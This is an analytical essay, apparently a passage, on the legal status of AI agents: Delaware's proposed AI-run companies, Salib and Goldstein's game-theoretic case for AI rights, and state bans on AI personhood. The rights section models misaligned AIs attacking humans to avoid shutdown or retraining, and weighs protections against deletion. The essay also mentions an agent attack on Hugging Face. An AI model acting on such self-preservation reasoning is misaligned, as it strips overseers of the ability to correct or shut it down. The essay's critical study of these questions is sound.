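The proposal's main limitation is that participation is voluntary. The anonymous flour seller would not sign up, and the bakery already knows whom to sue when an identifiable company uses an AI agent. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, cited Morgan Stanley's decision to give AI agents access to its trading platforms and argued that no clear party is accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. But if an agent acting for Morgan Stanley made a bad trade, Morgan Stanley would be an obvious defendant.

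The bakery could also form an ordinary LLC, put a human formally in charge and let that person use an AI agent. It would then have limited liability without having to meet the capital test. Zeberkiewicz describes the AIC's protection as the incentive to join, but the more distinctive benefits are the power to name software as manager, the possible waivers and the extra protection against claims that the company was only the member's instrument. The trial could still be useful if it showed how much capital such businesses need.

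### The case against it

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection for members looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Limited liability is easiest to justify when the people who bear the loss chose to deal with the company. A mill that receives Flour AIC's disclosures can demand payment in advance, but a café customer who falls ill from the flour never saw them and could not negotiate. Compulsory insurance for injuries to outsiders would protect that customer better than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets without knowing how much harm an agent might cause.

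Courts outside Delaware might not honour the protection either if one of their own residents sued, a question raised by The Innovation Attorney. Under the draft, Delaware law governs the member's liability, but a court in Pennsylvania would decide for itself whether to apply that law to an injury there.

Norm Ai's role creates a conflict of interest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the company as leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry's involvement. The Next Web reports that Norm Ai helped design the proposal, and The Innovation Attorney reports that the statute was "drafted alongside" the company, although Spotlight Delaware names Zeberkiewicz as the principal drafter. Norm Ai sells tools for supervising agents, and every AIC would need to document its agent's actions, though the text does not require anyone to buy Norm Ai's software.

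Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit". The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and run the programme.

Judges could do little to check those powers. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant. If the Secretary suspended Flour AIC, the bakery could appeal to the committee that the Secretary chairs, and no further. The Chief Justice's seat on the committee is also a problem, because disputes about an AIC's contracts could reach the Chief Justice's own court. Delaware could fix much of this without stopping the trial program by creating a limited right to have the Court of Chancery review suspensions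 and waivers, and by giving the Chief Justice's seat to another senior lawyer.

The public might also learn little from the experiment. Participants' records would be exempt from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators a full record, but interim reports are optional. The final report is due within six months of the last test, and the Act that requires it may have expired by then.

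These objections have reached Congress. On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor requesting documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027, so the bakery cannot form an AIC now.

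### Companies with no member

An older proposal would remove the member altogether. In 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might already let software control an LLC with no members. A founder would form the company, write an operating agreement that made it follow the software's decisions, fund it and then resign. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company after 90 days without a member, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override that rule. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay similarly found nothing in the law of several states that clearly prevented an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

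Delaware's draft rejects this model. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. But the draft allows an ordinary Delaware LLC to be the member and does not require a human to own that LLC. If Bayern's argument is right, someone could make a memberless LLC the member of Flour AIC. The committee could refuse the application, but requiring a human to ultimately control the member would be more reliable.

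A memberless company would have assets, unlike the bare legal person that Rajagopalan criticises, although the software running it would still own nothing. If the company bought $40,000 of flour and did not pay, the miller could seize whatever was in its account. But once the account was empty, no member would have a duty to refill it. The company would also have no owner who could retrain the software or withdraw its authority, so only a court or regulator could remove it.

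## Whether AI agents should have rights of their own

A bakery that delegates its purchasing to an AI agent owns the flour the agent buys, owes the money for it and can switch the agent off. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this arrangement will become dangerous once AI systems are capable enough and have goals of their own. To protect people, they would let such systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

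The argument covers AI systems that can plan strategically and are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people do not want. The systems must also have what the article calls moderate power, a real chance of escaping human control but no certainty of winning a fight. The argument does not cover software that can only order flour.

### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, a company that owns a misaligned AI can delete it and usually has good reason to. For example, an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can predict that it will be deleted, which would stop it from reaching its goals, so it has a reason to disable the company first, along with the police and courts that would take the company's side.

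Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who each choose to attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as one.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

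If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

Threats do not help, because a fine would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted. A treaty would not help either, since after a successful attack the losing side could not sue, and there might be no court left to hear the case.

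### A right not to be shut down

One possible remedy is to forbid owners to delete their AI systems while still letting them put the systems to work. In the model, when humans exploit the AI and it obeys, this protection raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. Neither side then gains by changing course, because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

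This peace is fragile because the transfer must exceed 1,000, or the AI will fight, and must also leave humans with more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. A transfer of 1,000 would then leave humans with 2,999, so no transfer can meet both conditions. The same is true whenever a lone attack yields 4,000 or less, even though the two sides may still face the original dilemma.

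The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because everything the right gives it comes from humans, who would gain by repealing it. If people expected the AI to grow stronger, they might attack while they could still win. Leaving the AI alone would be risky too, because it could then get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking humans.

### How repeated trade changes the payoffs

Both sides can gain from a contract. In one of the article's examples, an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goal. Without courts, each side would get a payoff of 3 if both kept the bargain, but 5 if it took what the other provided and gave nothing back, so neither would risk going first. If a court can make a cheater pay, cheating yields only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

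The two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks, since an attack ends the game. Each side gains 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

An AI agent needs property rights to keep what it earns. It also needs to be able to sue for deliberate harm, because otherwise a customer could make it agree to work for nothing by threatening to delete it.

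Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. A player who expects an attack still does better by attacking, which yields 1,000 instead of zero. Salib and Goldstein describe the game with trade as a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Granting AI systems rights would help partly by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

The evidence from human conflicts that trade promotes peace is encouraging but mixed. The article cites research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. It also cites an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings may not apply to AI agents, which,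 unlike the people studied, could copy themselves.

### Why delegated powers cannot do the same work

If the bakery's agent talks a miller down from $4,900 to $4,300, the bakery keeps the $600. Suppose the agent's real goal is to discover prime numbers, as in another of the article's examples. The discount gives it no computing time to look for them. The owner could promise it an hour of computing for every good deal, but the agent could not enforce the promise, and she could delete the agent the next day. Trading for the bakery therefore has no value to this agent, so it faces the same choice as in the first game.

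A trust could do some of what rights would do for an agent. The Uniform Trust Code allows people to set money aside for a purpose that benefits no particular person, usually for up to 21 years, and a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust. The bakery could fund a trust that paid for a search for prime numbers. If the trust were irrevocable, the bakery could not take the money back, but it could still delete the agent. The agent would also depend on a human to enforce the trust.

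Delegated powers suit AI agents that the principal can control, and their safety depends on that control. They therefore do not solve the problem of a capable AI system with goals of its own.

### Objections to the proposal

**The payoffs are assumptions.** Salib and Goldstein reply that the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. That is true of the first game. They also accept that the starting point might not be a prisoner's dilemma, and say they chose it partly because it is the hardest case. If each side already preferred peace whenever the other kept it, reassurance might be enough to keep the peace, without letting AIs own property.

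In the trading game, however, the size of the payoffs matters a great deal. The article leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and states that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace became the better choice. But if each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, perhaps because the relationship might end, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and peace would never beat a lone attack. The discount has to be below 0.06% a trade for peace to be better, though it could be almost 6% if each trade were worth 300. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if it is large or frequent compared with what an attacker could seize.

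The model also assumes that a player who attacks after years of trade ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it had earned before. An AI that could keep its earnings would compare the 5,000 only with its earnings from future trade. There must also be no known last trade, because each side would have a reason to attack when it came.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if its robots could do the job better. The argument no longer holds if the AI is short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then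 have a strong incentive to take the energy for itself.

**Property could make an AI more powerful.** An AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst, granting rights would delay the conflict. Rights would increase the danger only if the AI could use them to become so strong that it no longer feared a conflict with humans or needed to trade with them.

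This reply depends on conflict being almost certain without rights, which is a result of the model, not an observation. If the chance of conflict without rights is instead 20%, and humans would lose half the time, their chance of defeat is 10%. If rights halve the chance of conflict but make the AI rich enough to win every time, the chance of defeat is still 10%. If conflict without rights is certain, the chance of defeat is 50%, and rights that cut the chance of conflict by more than half reduce it even if the AI then wins every time.

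A richer AI might also agree to peace only on terms that are worse for humans. In another of the article's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting and should accept any split that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% and humans only 8%. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it might leave humans with little more than 8%.

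Salib and Goldstein would add duties to limit this danger. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. It could also require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much power an AI stood to gain, because buying equipment for an attack may not hurt anyone until the attack begins. Someone would still have to detect such purchases, even as AI systems become harder to monitor.

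**Giving agents rights would weaken revocation.** The bakery could still withdraw a rights-holding agent's authority to buy flour, just as it can dismiss a human buyer, but it could not freely delete the agent or take its savings. An agent dismissed for fraud could rent its own servers and keep operating. With legal interests of its own, it might even hold a power the bakery could not revoke.

The article replies that people would unite to override AI rights after a serious attack, and that this would raise fewer moral problems than overriding human rights, because the law would have granted AI rights to keep humans safe. But the proposal works only if AI systems trust people to respect their rights, and an AI that expects people to cancel those rights in a crisis has a reason to act before one comes. The expected gains from trade may reassure it, but only if they are as large as the model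 assumes.

**Aligned agents do not need rights as an incentive.** An agent whose only goals are the bakery's has no use for its own bank account. Salib and Goldstein do not dispute this, but they argue for rights as a safeguard because nobody knows how to make AI goals reliably match human ones. They add that even well-aligned agents would benefit from using prices to see where resources are most useful. The bakery could get much of that benefit by giving each agent an internal budget without letting it own the money.

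Rights granted as insurance against misaligned agents are hard to target, because a misaligned agent has good reason to hide its goals. A legislature that wanted to cover every dangerous system would probably have to give rights to many harmless ones, and their owners would then have to pay for work that now costs them only the computing.

### Which rights, and when

Salib and Goldstein do not propose to treat AI systems like human citizens. They would deny these systems any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, because either could quickly upset the balance of power. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which could hide dangerous new abilities. They take no firm position on voting and free speech. They point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without having a vote.

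They also accept that giving AIs rights cannot protect people from every AI. A system that could defeat people with little loss to itself, or that needed nothing from them, would have no reason to trade with them. By contrast, people can control a weak system without giving it rights.

The article says AIs should receive rights by the time the first moderately powerful AI arrives, but that moment may be hard to recognise. It classes existing systems as weak because their owners can switch them off. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the boundary between weak and moderately powerful AI less clear, although it does not prove that those agents could have resisted a shutdown.

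Given this uncertainty, Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. By granting rights early, people would give up the chance to take everything a weak AI produced, and that sacrifice would make their promise to cooperate more believable. Salib and Goldstein think the ideal time is when AI systems can use the rights to their own benefit. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains. AI agents can make them too. One that ran a shop gave The Wall Street Journal's reporters a PlayStation 5, and it would soon have lost any property of its own.

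### Duties without rights, and rights in bundles

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes giving AI agents legal duties without first giving them rights. Developers would train agents to obey their principals only within the law, starting with high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent would refuse if a bakery owner told it to fix bread prices with a rival.

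Law-following AI avoids much of Salib and Goldstein's objection to threats because it depends on training rather than fear of punishment. But a developer that cannot give an AI the right goals may also fail to train it to respect the law. Even imperfect training would be useful for today's purchasing agents. The bakery could combine it with spending caps and still switch the agent off.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and co-authors, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately for particular purposes. For example, a legislature could let people sue an AI agent and collect from a registered fund without giving the agent a vote or protecting it from deletion. Company law already works in a similar way, since a company can own property but cannot marry.

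Some parts of the bundle are of little use without others. A duty to pay damages, for example, achieves little if the agent has no assets. Lawmakers also have to know which problem they are solving, because a registered fund would help an unpaid miller but would not make a misaligned agent less afraid of deletion.

| Proposal | Who keeps the gains | Whether the owner can delete the AI | What restrains the AI |
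|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated powers | The principal | Yes | Outside limits and revocation |
| Law-following AI | The principal | Yes | Training to obey the law |
| Bundles | Depends on the bundle | Depends on the bundle | Sanctions chosen for the purpose |
| Private-law rights | The AI, for its own bargains | Not freely, since the AI could sue | What it would lose by attacking |

### Whether delegation could be servitude

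The case for AI rights has so far rested on human safety, but a moral case starts from the AI's own interests. If an AI system could suffer or had a will of its own, making it work for an owner who kept everything it earned and could delete it would resemble servitude. The Roman *peculium* gave enslaved people commercial powers without rights in the same way.

The usual argument against giving AI agents rights is that nobody owes anything to a tool. Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma legislator, told Oklahoma Voice that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Kiowa County Press). AI systems cannot be wronged if they have no interests, but calling them tools does not establish that they have none.

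Nobody can currently settle whether AI agents should have rights of their own. Salib and Goldstein say philosophers disagree about what a being needs for its treatment to matter morally: consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, or only desires and goals. Scientists also have competing theories of how consciousness arises. An AI's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence that it has them, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

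*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, states that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years. Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". Its researchers have found structures in the model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, but they cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. The survey measures opinion, and AI researchers have no reliable test for experience. Still, the estimates are high enough that the question should not be dismissed, though they do not justify treating AI systems as victims already.

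Even if AI systems had interests, they would not necessarily need the right to make contracts or own property. Cruelty laws protect dogs, which cannot own anything. A legislature could similarly limit how people treat AI systems while keeping every purchase in the principal's name. Authorizing an agent to order flour does not make its position any worse, because its owner would control it just as much if it only drafted orders for her to send.

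Some people think servitude is wrong because it involves being owned, however kindly, and protecting AI agents from cruelty would not answer that objection. Salib and Goldstein have a better answer, because contract and property rights would let an AI pursue its own good without anyone else having to know what that was. But the AI's developer would have shaped its wishes. If a company trained an agent to want only to buy flour cheaply, the agent's willingness to do so would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair.

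In the meantime, a company could store a retired model instead of deleting it. Storage would cost little, and the company could reverse the decision later, whereas a grant of property might be irreversible.

### State laws against AI personality

Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review reports that Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court. At least six other states have considered bills, and some of these cover far more than AI. Washington's bill would also deny legal status to the weather. It was introduced after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights.

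Three of the bills had made little or no further progress by early December 2026:

- **Oklahoma.** The House passed Maynard's bill, HB 3546, by 94 votes to 2 in March. LegiList's *HB 3546* shows it awaiting a floor vote on 21 April and lists nothing later. The session ended in May, according to Hoberock (2026), in *New Oklahoma laws that took effect on Nov. 1*. Maynard hopes to bring back some of his ideas on AI in new bills, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported.
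- **Ohio.** House Bill 469 dates from September 2025. Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, at which the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows no committee approval. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that legislators were unlikely to pass AI rules before their December deadline.
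- **Missouri.** A committee approved HB 1746 by 9 votes to 0 in March, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The legislative tracker Ungovr reports that it and a companion bill died when the session ended.

The three enacted laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal in those states. A ban on personhood does not by itself prevent delegation, because software can send the bakery's orders without being a legal person, but the ban makes it harder for a court to treat the software as a legal agent.

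Ohio's bill goes further. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reported. Making people responsible for their software would achieve that. But Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also make it void to appoint an AI system as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity. It would refuse to recognise AI systems as legal entities that can own or control property, including financial accounts. The bill would probably affect delegated powers like this:

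| What the bakery lets the AI agent do | Probable effect of the Ohio bill |
|---|---|
| Order flour within a cap | Allowed, with the bakery responsible for any harm |
| Pay with a capped card | Allowed, because the bakery still controls the account |
| Move money with the main banking login | Unclear, because the agent might "control" the account |
| Act as purchasing manager | Unclear, and more likely to be void the wider its authority |
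| Manage a company, as in Delaware's proposal | Void |

In the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, Strohacker (2025) interprets the property clause as a ban on recognising an AI system as an "owner, controller, or title holder". On that reading, the clause concerns an AI system's legal status, not whether it can operate a bank account for someone else. The bill also assigns assets "managed" by an AI system to the person responsible for it, which supports this reading because the provision would be pointless if AI systems could not manage assets.

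However, that part assigns the assets to whoever is responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation", which could mean several different companies. Read literally, it might give a software vendor a claim to the bakery's flour. The bill also leaves unclear what happens to a contract that an AI manager has already signed. The miller should still be able to hold the bakery to the order, since otherwise the bakery could escape its debts by pointing out that it had appointed the manager unlawfully.

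The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* contained nearly the same bans on AI managers and AI property. It would also have shielded companies that followed approved risk standards from punitive damages for negligence, including gross negligence. This would have reduced what some victims could recover, although the act was meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their software.

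An essay in The Regulatory Review objects that these measures close the question permanently, because none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. A later legislature could still repeal any of them, but old laws often survive because nobody makes time to reconsider them. The essay suggests a ten-year limit, which would keep the ban in force for now and make legislators look at the evidence again. Ohio could improve its bill further by separating the ban on AI personality from the ban on AI managers, because the arguments about consciousness are irrelevant to whether software should run a company.

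### Handing over decisions

A law denying AI systems legal personality would not stop people from giving them a great deal of power, because software can make decisions for a person without having any rights. In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how far this should go. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

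Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

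An AI agent that buys flour for a bakery is plainly performing a task. The case is less clear when a city lets an agent decide every application for a café permit, because each decision is a task but together they determine who may open a café. The city could keep control by letting applicants appeal to an official with the time and authority to overrule the agent.
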